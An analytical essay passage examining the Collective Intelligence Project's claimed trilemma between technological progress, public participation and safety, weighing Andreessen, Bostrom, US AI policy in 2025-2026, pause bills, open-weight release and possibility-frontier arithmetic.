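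Buterin proposed "defensive acceleration" in a November 2023 essay. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. These protect their users without a central authority deciding who can be trusted. His proposal is close to differential technological development, but with a strong preference for decentralised power. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that if milder measures such as legal liability weren't enough, the world might need the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, which would mean giving up progress for safety.

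Danielle Allen, one of Siddarth's co-authors on the 2021 manifesto, defends "power-sharing liberalism" in *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023). She argues that the right to take part in governing is as basic as the right to be left alone, and that a society may not trade it for prosperity. She could hold this view even if the trilemma is true. She would then say that participation must be kept, and the remaining question would be how much progress to exchange for how much safety.

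### Who uses the trilemma

Few researchers have taken up the framing directly. The clearest case is *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao et al., 2026), a paper about training language models. It examines "edge" cases, in which a model's objectives conflict, the people affected legitimately disagree, or the model lacks information it needs to answer responsibly. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 such prompts, gave them to four models, and judged that only 13.7 percent of the responses handled the difficulty properly.

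Bao and colleagues discuss the trilemma in an appendix, where they cite the roadmap and call it a "perceived trade-off". They think it matters when a developer has to settle on one rule for everybody, such as the basic safety principles of a widely used model. They say ordinary training follows the developer's idea of progress and the regulator's idea of safety, and leaves the public out. They call the supposed choice a "false dichotomy" and describe democratic participation as a condition of legitimate governance.

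They don't test this, and their own mathematics gives a reason for caution. Elsewhere in the appendix they define a policy $\pi^*$, meaning a way for the model to behave, as Pareto optimal if

$$\nexists\, \pi' : \; J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi^*) \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } J_k(\pi') > J_k(\pi^*) \text{ for some } k$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$. In words, no other policy does at least as well on everything and better on something. The same test works for institutions, with progress, participation and safety as the objectives. If today's arrangements fall short of the optimum, reformers can improve one good without harming the others, and some combinations of reforms may improve all three. Once arrangements reach the optimum, a gain in one good has to cost some of another. So the dichotomy is false only if current institutions are wasteful, which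 CIP believes and Bao and colleagues assume.

Ovadya and colleagues give the trilemma less attention. They cite the whitepaper once, in a list of possible approaches to democratising AI, and the roadmap for the term "democratic AI". Their main contribution is a scale of how much decision-making power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They answer the objection that democracy would slow AI development, arguing that it need not if people invest in better methods. But they think the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. They count emergencies as a reason to hand over less power.

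Ovadya has ties to CIP's work, since he wrote a paper on democratising AI with Siddarth in 2023, and he and his co-authors thank Allen and Weyl for their comments. A keyword search of research preprints found no other paper that uses the trilemma, although it would miss books, policy documents and papers that describe the idea in other words. CIP's experiments have been discussed more widely than its theory. Both papers discuss the model constitution that members of the public helped to write for Anthropic, without using the whitepaper's three camps.

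## The three camps in their own terms

People in each of CIP's three camps have explained their own reasons, some before the whitepaper and some after, and most would reject the trade-off CIP attributes to them. Champions of progress think technology makes people safer. Those who want to restrict dangerous technology think control would let research continue. Many who want public limits say they object to where technology is heading and to who decides that.

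### Progress without delay

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published eight months after CIP's launch, became the best-known defence of this camp. Andreessen thinks economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He expects a society that stops growing to fight over a fixed stock of wealth and eventually collapse.

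He also argues that innovators keep very little of what they create, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that they capture about 2 percent of the value of their technology. He concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". But Nordhaus worked from productivity figures for American business, which don't subtract harm to bystanders. His estimate is good evidence that ordinary inventions benefit their users far more than their makers, though it can't settle whether the startup in CIP's example should edit pathogens.

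If technology does this much good, delaying it does a lot of harm. Andreessen believes AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder". The language is extreme, but the point is fair, since a death from waiting for a cure is as great a loss as a death from a reckless one.

Some arithmetic shows how far the point goes. Suppose a year's delay costs $L$ lives that the technology would have saved, and lowers by $\Delta p$ the probability of a catastrophe that would kill $N$ people. Counting only lives, the delay is worth it if

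$$\Delta p \cdot N > L$$

If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a delay that causes a million deaths is justified if it reduces the risk by one in 8,000. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would break even by reducing the risk by three quarters of a percentage point. So Andreessen can be right that delay kills people and still be wrong to oppose it. The dispute is about the size of the reduction in risk, $\Delta p$, and he gives no estimate of it. He includes "existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, in a list of names for what he calls a demoralization campaign against technology.

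He would probably say that $\Delta p$ is zero or negative, because he thinks progress itself produces safety. He believes technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. His examples are the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, heating for cold and vaccines for pandemics. Those problems are all much older than modern technology, so solving them doesn't show that technology can fix problems it created. As evidence of that, he points out that Americans now emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago. But the American population has roughly tripled in that time, and warming depends on total emissions.

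Nuclear power supports his argument better. He blames the precautionary principle for stopping its spread. The principle holds that people should act against a serious danger before science has proved it. He recalls Richard Nixon's 1973 plan for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. If countries burned coal instead, their caution about one danger made another worse. CIP partly agrees, since it criticises the anti-technology camp for neglecting nuclear power.

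Andreessen's last argument is that liberal democracies that fall behind in technology lose to autocracies, which leaves everyone worse off. The US government has made this its main argument. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Donald Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. Ford (2025) summarises the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to TIME, the plan tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and threatens to limit AI funding for states whose laws the government considers too burdensome.

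Vice President JD Vance had already told a summit in Paris that February that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as The Spectator reported. In the same speech he denied that all safety concerns should "go out the window". Hodges (2025) noted this caveat with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the leading developers to slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump replied that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called the companies' concerns a hoax. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected instead that established companies wanted rules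 to keep out newer rivals.

Sacks also argued that companies already face enormous product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, so a company that fears its own model can hold it back without anyone's permission. Liability does give companies a reason to avoid damage they could afford to pay for. It gives them much less reason to worry about a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, which is the kind Amodei had in mind.

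Two weeks later Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. He said the race with China would have no "second place", as Mint reported in *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He also said the US was leading "by a lot", which weakens the argument, because a country with a long lead can lose some of it and stay ahead. And the race only explains why the US shouldn't slow down alone, not why it should reject an agreement under which both countries slow down and can check on each other. Trump opposes that too. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), though he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully.

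CIP's description of "capitalist acceleration" fits Andreessen on markets, profit and consumer choice. It fits him less well on safety, because he doesn't think he is sacrificing any. It fits the government worse. The whitepaper describes startups and investors making decentralised decisions, whereas the White House treats AI as a contest between countries and puts pressure on American states that want their own rules. The government hasn't entirely given up on safety either. On the day Trump promised never to stifle AI, he and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews, as Business Standard reported in *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by independent board members by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US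 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord gives the public no role, and companies can leave it.

Andreessen would probably reply that the fourth path already exists. He calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence" and an individualistic way to get better collective results. Like CIP, he wants people with local knowledge to make decisions, but he thinks they do so when they buy, sell and start companies. He also counts "vetocracy", a system in which too many people can block a decision, among his enemies, and he could see a citizens' assembly as one more veto. CIP can answer that a market leaves out people harmed by a sale they took no part in.

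Trump said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Voters choose the president, so this is a thin theory of public participation. Elections can also give power to people who want stricter limits on AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and some of them immediately called for a pause on advanced AI.

### Safety through control

The whitepaper's main text for its second camp is Bostrom's 2019 essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

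The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organisations can make. In his central thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining would spread the idea. If he persuaded the US government to ban nuclear research, the ban would make people curious, and some would work out the reason. Foreign scientists would discover it independently. The government could try to confiscate glass, metal and batteries, but these are everywhere. Eventually somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity, and others would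 follow. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, informants, police raids and summary executions for possessing banned materials. In his pessimistic version, societies break up into factions fighting nuclear civil wars.

He generalises this into the hypothesis that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no world authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population,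 or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which need different remedies:

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easily made nuclear bombs | Mass destruction becomes cheap enough for a few willing individuals | Policing that prevents the act |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
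| Type 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people profit from small harms that add up | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
| Type 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Careful people proceed without knowing the risk | More caution, which Bostrom considers a weak protection |

He then goes through the other ways out. Giving up technological development altogether is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. His own principle of differential technological development can buy time but doesn't help if protection remains much harder than destruction. Making people less murderous would help surprisingly little. Suppose that the number of willing destroyers needed for a catastrophe could lie anywhere across $k$ orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. Halving the number of such people then lowers the probability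 of catastrophe by about

$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{k}$$

This is 10 percentage points if $k$ is 3 and 5 points if $k$ is 6, about the size of the reduction that Bostrom suggests.

That leaves policing and global governance. To show what sufficient policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if somebody seems to be preparing something terrible. He estimates that at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

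CIP overstates Bostrom's position when it says that the hypothesis "advocates for total global surveillance". Bostrom regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sets out the conditions under which surveillance would be necessary and says that they give people *a* reason to support it, whose strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He declines to judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against it, which include the risks that despotic regimes would protect themselves from rebellion, that majorities would impose their views on everybody, and that a world government could never be removed. For the near term he suggests much more modest measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers.

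CIP's reading has some basis. Bostrom argues against waiting until a danger is visible, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might last only hours. He suggests that states could build the capability and leave it mostly unused. He accepts that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks the risk might be worth taking. For someone who considers the hypothesis quite likely, he makes most of the case for the policy, even though he doesn't recommend it.

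The essay is harder to classify on participation. The policing Bostrom has in mind would suppress only acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, so it would enforce something close to a consensus. But his argument doesn't require the public to design or approve the system. He remarks that the hypothesis is compatible with one dominant superpower imposing a solution on everyone else. He also sees control as a way to protect progress, since it would make further research safe even if the urn does contain a black ball.

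Proposals for AI have been more specific. In May 2023 Altman asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Later that year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. Like Bostrom, the three reason that if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, having fewer developers reduces the risk.

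Others want state control for the opposite purpose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no startup could handle superintelligence or keep its secrets from China, and that the US government would have to run the work. That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Both proposals would take decisions away from the public, as CIP says this camp does, but both aim for more than basic progress. Bostrom had treated such a race as a danger. In a note to his essay, he describes a leading developer who must either launch an AI before it is safe or give up the lead to someone more reckless.

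Those who worry most about easy destruction would find the fourth path irrelevant. CIP's methods help a group find out what most of its members want, and almost everyone already agrees that nobody should blow up a city. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. Agreement among everyone else wouldn't stop them, and open debate might even help them if it required people to describe the danger.

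The objection is much weaker for the other kinds of vulnerability. Arms races and climate change are failures to agree, or to keep agreements, which is the sort of problem CIP exists to work on. Even surveillance raises the question of who oversees it. Bostrom suggests a design in which several independent parties must give permission before the system reveals anything about anyone. CIP could reasonably say that the public should help choose those parties.

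### Public limits

CIP's "shared stagnation" camp groups together people with different complaints. Some want more proof of safety before a technology spreads, others want its gains distributed differently, and others want rich countries to use fewer resources.

The official form of the precautionary principle is milder than its critics suggest. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the 1998 Wingspread statement, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists went further. They put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity and said that anyone it might affect must take part in the decision. They saw participation as part of good safety policy. CIP's scheme has no place for that view, because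 it treats safety in this camp as merely "basic".

Andreessen says the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was an early concern. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a better objection, which is that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, including precaution, because regulation also creates risks. A ban on a new drug, for example, protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease. The Rio version avoids this problem because it calls only for cost-effective measures. But regulators then have to judge which measures are cost-effective, and two people who accept the principle can disagree about that for nuclear power or AI.

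The European Union, which CIP puts in this camp, denies that it is choosing participation over progress. In the first article of its AI Act, its lawmakers say they want to encourage the uptake of trustworthy AI and support innovation as well as protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Their stated purpose is close to CIP's own.

Labour critics more often dispute the direction of technology than its speed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, mostly targeted employers who used machines to undercut wages or make shoddy goods, and often left other employers' machines alone. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new machines have raised most people's living standards only when workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains, and when the technology gave them new tasks as well as taking over old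 ones. They want governments to use taxes and subsidies to encourage tools that make workers more useful.

The 2021 manifesto that CIP co-founder Siddarth wrote with Acemoglu and others is based on the same idea. It made the strongest argument for the camp that CIP later accused of resisting progress.

The contract that Hollywood's writers won in 2023, after a 148-day strike, is an example of this kind of limit. It restricts how studios use AI but doesn't restrict the technology itself. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and they can't reduce a writer's credit by treating AI output as a writer's work. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees.

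Degrowth writers do want some production to shrink. The anthropologist Jason Hickel, in *Less Is More* (2020), calls for a planned reduction in the energy and materials that rich countries use. He would cut back arms, advertising, private jets and industrial beef, and expand health care, public transport and renewable energy. He isn't against invention, but he doubts that efficiency can improve fast enough while output keeps growing. The relevant arithmetic is

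$$\frac{E_1}{E_0} = (1+g)(1+c)$$

where $E_0$ and $E_1$ are emissions in successive years, $g$ is the growth rate of output, and $c$ is the rate of change in emissions per dollar of output. A country that wants to cut emissions by 7 percent a year while growing by 2 percent must reduce emissions per dollar by about 8.8 percent a year. If it stops growing, it still needs 7 percent. If output shrinks by 2 percent a year, it needs about 5.1 percent.

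Growth does make it harder to cut emissions, as Hickel says, but most of the cuts have to come from cleaner technology even in a shrinking economy. A degrowth programme that held back technological investment, as CIP fears, would defeat its own purpose. Andreessen's position is difficult too, because he is counting on technology to cut emissions faster than growth adds to them. In the example, that means cutting emissions per dollar by nearly 9 percent every year.

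Critics within AI research also question its direction. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that researchers should weigh the environmental and financial costs of ever larger language models, document the data they use, and pursue other kinds of research. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected that the letter's warnings about future machine minds distracted from harms companies were already causing, and they wanted rules against exploitative practices. Both groups wanted to restrain AI developers, but they disagreed about why.

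The letter explicitly did not call for a pause on AI development in general. The institute went further in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement's signatories would give up one technology, at least for a time, for both safety and participation. They fit neither CIP's third camp, which keeps only basic safety, nor its second, because they give the public a veto.

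In 2026, members of the US Congress turned demands like these into bills. Heffernan (2026) summarises them in detail in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, although he considers them the dumbest idea in Washington. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres above 20 megawatts. The freeze would last until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, shared AI's gains with workers, kept data centres from raising power bills and gave each community a veto over each site, among other conditions. The act would also lead to a ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without similar laws, which partly answers the worry that a rival would take over.

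This bill comes closest to what CIP had in mind. Its sponsors want local decision-making and a halt to investment. The halt is formally temporary, but it would last indefinitely if Congress couldn't agree on the required laws, so opponents have reason to doubt that it is only about direction.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would require developers to stop training or modifying any system trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The threshold is about half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so the pause would cover every leading model. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, and people who recklessly broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. With this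 bill, progressive politicians, many of them also worried about jobs and electricity bills, have adopted the licensing and policing that CIP associates with technocrats.

By November, neither bill had become law, but the sponsors can point to public opinion. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent said technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society, and 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers. Those answers show widespread worry and support for stricter rules, but they don't show support for a freeze.

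These critics would ask whether the fourth path lets the public reject a technology. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing", in which companies collect people's views, often without paying them, to make a product look legitimate. A company that consults people about how its model should behave has already decided to build the model. A democratically elected board, which CIP's whitepaper suggests, could refuse to build something, but none of CIP's eight initial projects included a binding public vote on whether to develop a technology. The Hollywood writers got their rule through a strike rather than a consultation, and they can enforce it as a term of their contract.

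## Whether the three goals form a real trilemma

In a strict trilemma, such as the impossible trinity, you can have any two of the goals in full by giving up the third. For example, a country that gives up its own interest-rate policy can have both a fixed exchange rate and free movement of capital.

If progress, participation and safety formed a strict trilemma, a country could have any two by giving up the third. A country that gave up safety could have fast progress and full participation, perhaps by letting everyone build and share whatever they liked. One that gave up participation could make fast and safe progress in a guarded state laboratory. One that gave up progress could let voters ban every dangerous technology, and so have both safety and participation.

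Giving up one goal in a trilemma should secure the other two, but each camp CIP describes gives up one goal to get one other and keeps only a "basic" amount of the third. CIP has therefore described three two-way trade-offs.

Siddarth later claimed that nobody can have one of the goods without the other two, which is even further from a trilemma. If that were true, a society would have all three or none and would never have to choose between them.

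### The six possible trades

People can give up any of the three goals for either of the other two, which makes six possible trades, and CIP describes three of them.

| Gained | Given up | Kept at a basic level | Example | CIP's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Safety | Participation | Startups editing pathogens without oversight | Capitalist acceleration |
| Safety | Participation | Progress | Mass surveillance to prevent a catastrophe | Authoritarian technocracy |
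| Participation | Progress | Safety | Communities blocking new technology | Shared stagnation |
| Safety | Progress | Participation | A pause on training more capable AI | None |
| Participation | Safety | Progress | Releasing dangerous AI models to everyone | None |
| Progress | Participation | Safety | A national race in which the public has no say | None |

All three of the missing trades now have prominent supporters or practitioners. A pause appeals to some AI developers. According to The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026), Anthropic wrote in 2026 that slowing AI development, if it were possible, would likely be good because it would give people more time to deal with the implications. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of both laboratories and national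 governments, should set the speed. If her assembly voted to slow down, it would give up progress for both safety and participation, which is one of the trades in a strict trilemma that none of CIP's camps makes.

Opponents of a pause doubt that it would improve safety. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) objects to Senator Sanders's proposed freeze on data centres because it would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. If that is right, a country that paused alone would lose progress and gain little safety.

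Open release gives up safety for participation. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, anyone can run and alter it, and the developer can't take it back. In a 2023 essay for TIME, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the director of a research centre on AI risk, wrote that open-source code makes it harder for a few companies to hoard power, but that giving everyone access to highly destructive technology could end in catastrophe. They said governments restrict access to nuclear material and some pathogen research for this reason. More recently, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby estimates that Chinese developers are about eight months behind American ones. He expects them to publish a model that can hack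 as well as Anthropic's Mythos, which would make it available to every criminal organisation.

Many supporters of openness deny that they are giving up safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* argues that public laboratories and independent researchers add valuable work and keep knowledge from collecting in a few large companies. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, thinks both sides avoid looking at their own worst case. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the probable result of spreading AI widely is "chaos" and of locking it down, "dystopia". CIP's trilemma includes the lockdown but leaves out the chaos Harris expects from sharing.

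In the remaining trade, governments sacrifice participation for progress. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, reports that Trump has sought to prevent states from regulating AI. State law is one of the few ways American voters have any control over AI companies, so he would be limiting voters' say to help those companies move faster.

On the contents page of the whitepaper's PDF edition, the Collective Intelligence Project describes authoritarian technocracy as "Sacrificing participation for progress while maintaining basic safety", but the heading in the body has participation sacrificed for safety. The web edition has the body's version in both places, so the line on the PDF's contents page is almost certainly a mistake.

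If CIP had meant that authoritarian technocracy gives up participation for progress, two of its camps would put progress first and none would put safety first. But the mistake is easy to make, because China, CIP's example, fits either description. Its government overrode the public to control Covid, and it also overrides the public while pushing hard to lead in AI, a goal that "basic progress" describes poorly.

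The three trades that CIP did intend also have an awkward mathematical property. Suppose each camp ranks the good it pursues first, the good it keeps at a basic level second, and the good it gives up last:

- Accelerationists: progress, participation, safety
- Technocrats: safety, progress, participation
- Supporters of shared stagnation: participation, safety, progress

If the camps are the same size and vote on two goods at a time, progress beats participation, participation beats safety, and safety beats progress, each by two to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. The camps couldn't settle their argument by majority vote, however well informed they were, and whoever chose the order of the votes could choose the result. CIP has an answer in quadratic voting, which lets people spend more credits on the goods they care about most. This produces a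 total for each good, and totals can't form a cycle.

### The possibility frontier

A society has to trade progress, participation and safety against one another only when it is on its possibility frontier, where it can't gain more of one without losing some of another. Inside the frontier, all three can increase together. Weyl and Tang draw this kind of limit as a curve.

An invented example makes the difference clearer. Suppose that somebody could score progress, participation and safety from 0 to 10, and that the scores could never add up to more than some limit $T$:

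$$x + y + z \le T$$

where $x$ is progress, $y$ is participation and $z$ is safety. Let $T$ be 20. A country with 8 for progress, 3 for participation and 4 for safety has a total of 15, so it is 5 points short of what it could have. With better institutions it could move to 9, 5 and 6, and every score would rise. Its total would then be 20, and if it wanted to raise safety from 6 to 8 it would have to lose two points elsewhere.

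The choice people face depends on $T$. If $T$ is 30, they can have 10 of each goal and there is no trilemma. If $T$ is 20, they face a strict trilemma, because they can have 10 of two goals only by having 0 of the third.

If "basic" means a score of 5, each of CIP's camps scores 10, 5 and 0 on the three goals, for a total of 15. When the maximum total $T$ is 20, each camp could raise the goal it gave up from 0 to 5 without lowering the other two. When $T$ is 15, the camps are already on the frontier, and better institutions can only help them choose a different mixture.

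CIP therefore in effect claims that present governance lies inside the frontier. This could be true even if the goods are not compatible in general, and it could stop being true once reformers made the easy improvements. CIP could also be right if better tools for making decisions raised $T$ itself, as Weyl and Tang hope in *Plurality*. But technology can also lower $T$. If anyone could make Bostrom's bomb out of glass and batteries, people would have less safety at every level of freedom.

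Progress, participation and safety have no natural numerical scale, and a gain in safety need not mean an equal loss of progress. The practical test is to look for a reform that improves one of the three without worsening the others.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the assumption that safer AI development necessarily means slower progress, and argue that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building their capacity to act. If they are right, current policy could be made safer with little loss of progress. But a policy that is good for both safety and progress can still reduce participation, for instance if companies report dangers to officials in secret, so CIP would need to check its effect on participation too.

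Bengio and Privitera went further in 2023 and claimed that four policies would together achieve all three goals. They wanted governments to invest in beneficial uses of existing AI, fund research on making AI trustworthy, put AI under democratic oversight, and monitor who is developing the most advanced models. The first two mostly require money, and spending more can often advance all three goals.

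Monitoring is different because Bengio and Privitera suggest pairing it with licences, so that only certified laboratories could train the next generation of models. They add that it might become necessary to slow or pause some development worldwide. Licensing would shut out developers without a licence, and a pause would stop progress for as long as it lasted. These may be good policies, but they trade participation or progress for safety, even though Bengio and Privitera say that nobody has to choose among the three goals.

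### The loose terms

Whether a society is inside the frontier also depends on what counts as each good, and CIP's definitions are broad. For example, it accepts consumer choice as a basic form of participation. Someone who chooses one chatbot over another gives the company a little information about what they like, but has no say in whether it should build the next one.

If shopping counts as participation, almost every country has a basic level of it. Chinese citizens can choose among phones and apps, yet CIP says the camp it illustrates with China has sacrificed participation. CIP also doesn't say how much is "basic", so it can always classify an apparent counterexample as a case where people kept only a little of one good.

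Participation can also mean using a technology or controlling it. Bengio and Privitera argue that society might not want to democratise access to dangerous systems but urgently needs to democratise oversight of them. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access but leaves the decision to publish with the company, while a public vote to keep the weights secret gives the public control without access. Even if they agree about every fact, someone who takes participation to mean access will see it conflict with safety much more often than someone who takes it to mean oversight.

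CIP's definition of safety hides a trade-off between safety and progress. If "disproportionate" risks are those out of proportion to the benefits, a dangerous technology counts as safe once it is useful enough. A society could then accept more danger in exchange for more progress without giving up any safety as CIP defines it, even though more people might die.

CIP also claims that people who govern technology usually make these sacrifices. In its whitepaper, it writes that the camps' assumptions lead "reliably" to the three failure modes, but in a shorter statement of its aims it says more cautiously that the camps "tend to" sacrifice one good for another. To support either version, CIP would need a list of technologies and a judgement about how people governed each one.

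CIP illustrates the trilemma with examples rather than a survey of technologies. Only two of the examples, China's Covid policy and recent EU policy, are things governments have done, and CIP qualifies its examples of acceleration with "perhaps". It also doesn't say which goal anyone gave up to get birth control, air travel or the Internet, which it lists as transformative technologies. A proper survey would have to include technologies like these, which most people now take for granted. Badly governed technologies are more likely to provoke angry disputes, so counting only the disputed ones would make failure look more common than it is.

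### A map of attitudes

The best defence of CIP is that it never claimed to prove that the three goals must conflict. When Siddarth, Huang and Wang announced the project, they called the trilemma a "conceptual framework", and the whitepaper is about trade-offs that different camps assume. Bengio and Privitera also read it this way, taking CIP to mean that people who discuss these three values are especially prone to either-or thinking.

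They connected this to false polarisation, in which people believe they disagree more than they do. The belief can come true, because someone who expects an opponent to be hostile may reply in harsher language. Bengio and Privitera think most people care about all three values, so a map that makes the supposed conflict visible could help them see it as exaggerated. That would be useful, and it doesn't require proof about what is possible. But agreement about values can't remove a real limit, just as a couple who both want a large, central and cheap flat may still be unable to find one.

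As a description of the views people hold, the trilemma needs to include only the trade-offs they actually favour. It was a reasonable rough description in early 2023. By 2026 it left out supporters of a pause, supporters of open release, and governments that put the AI race first, so anyone using it would have to misclassify them.

Andreessen denies making the trade that CIP's map attributes to his camp, and so does a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. The firm complains that people in Washington present AI governance as a series of "false choices" that pit innovation against safety, a complaint CIP could also make. An investor in AI companies has an interest in saying that safety requires no sacrifice, so the complaint isn't strong evidence about what the firm would do when the two conflict. Still, if the camps all deny that they are giving anything up, their disagreement is partly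 about facts, such as how dangerous the technology is and whether regulators make it safer, and asking the public about its values won't settle those questions.

### Other trilemmas

Several other writers have since described AI governance as a trilemma, but with different goals. Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, asks what governments need for their AI rules to protect human rights. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, in Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026), starts from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and the question of who controls the technology. Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum published "The AI Trilemma" in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026, according to a Council on Foreign Relations list of publications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a fourth version to compare national laws.

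| Version | The three corners | What is missing, and where |
|---|---|---|
| CIP | Progress, participation, safety | A different good in each camp |
| Risse | Power to enforce rules, control of leading technology, commitment to human rights | Rights in China, enforcement in the US, technology in the EU |
| Social Europe | Public control of AI infrastructure, democratic accountability, competitiveness | Accountability in China, public control in the US, perhaps competitiveness in the EU |
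| Elbaum and Mallaby | A lead over China, a reassured public, continued innovation | The US struggles to combine them |
| *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* | Technical feasibility, legitimacy, economic viability | Each regime weights the corners differently; China gives up legitimacy |

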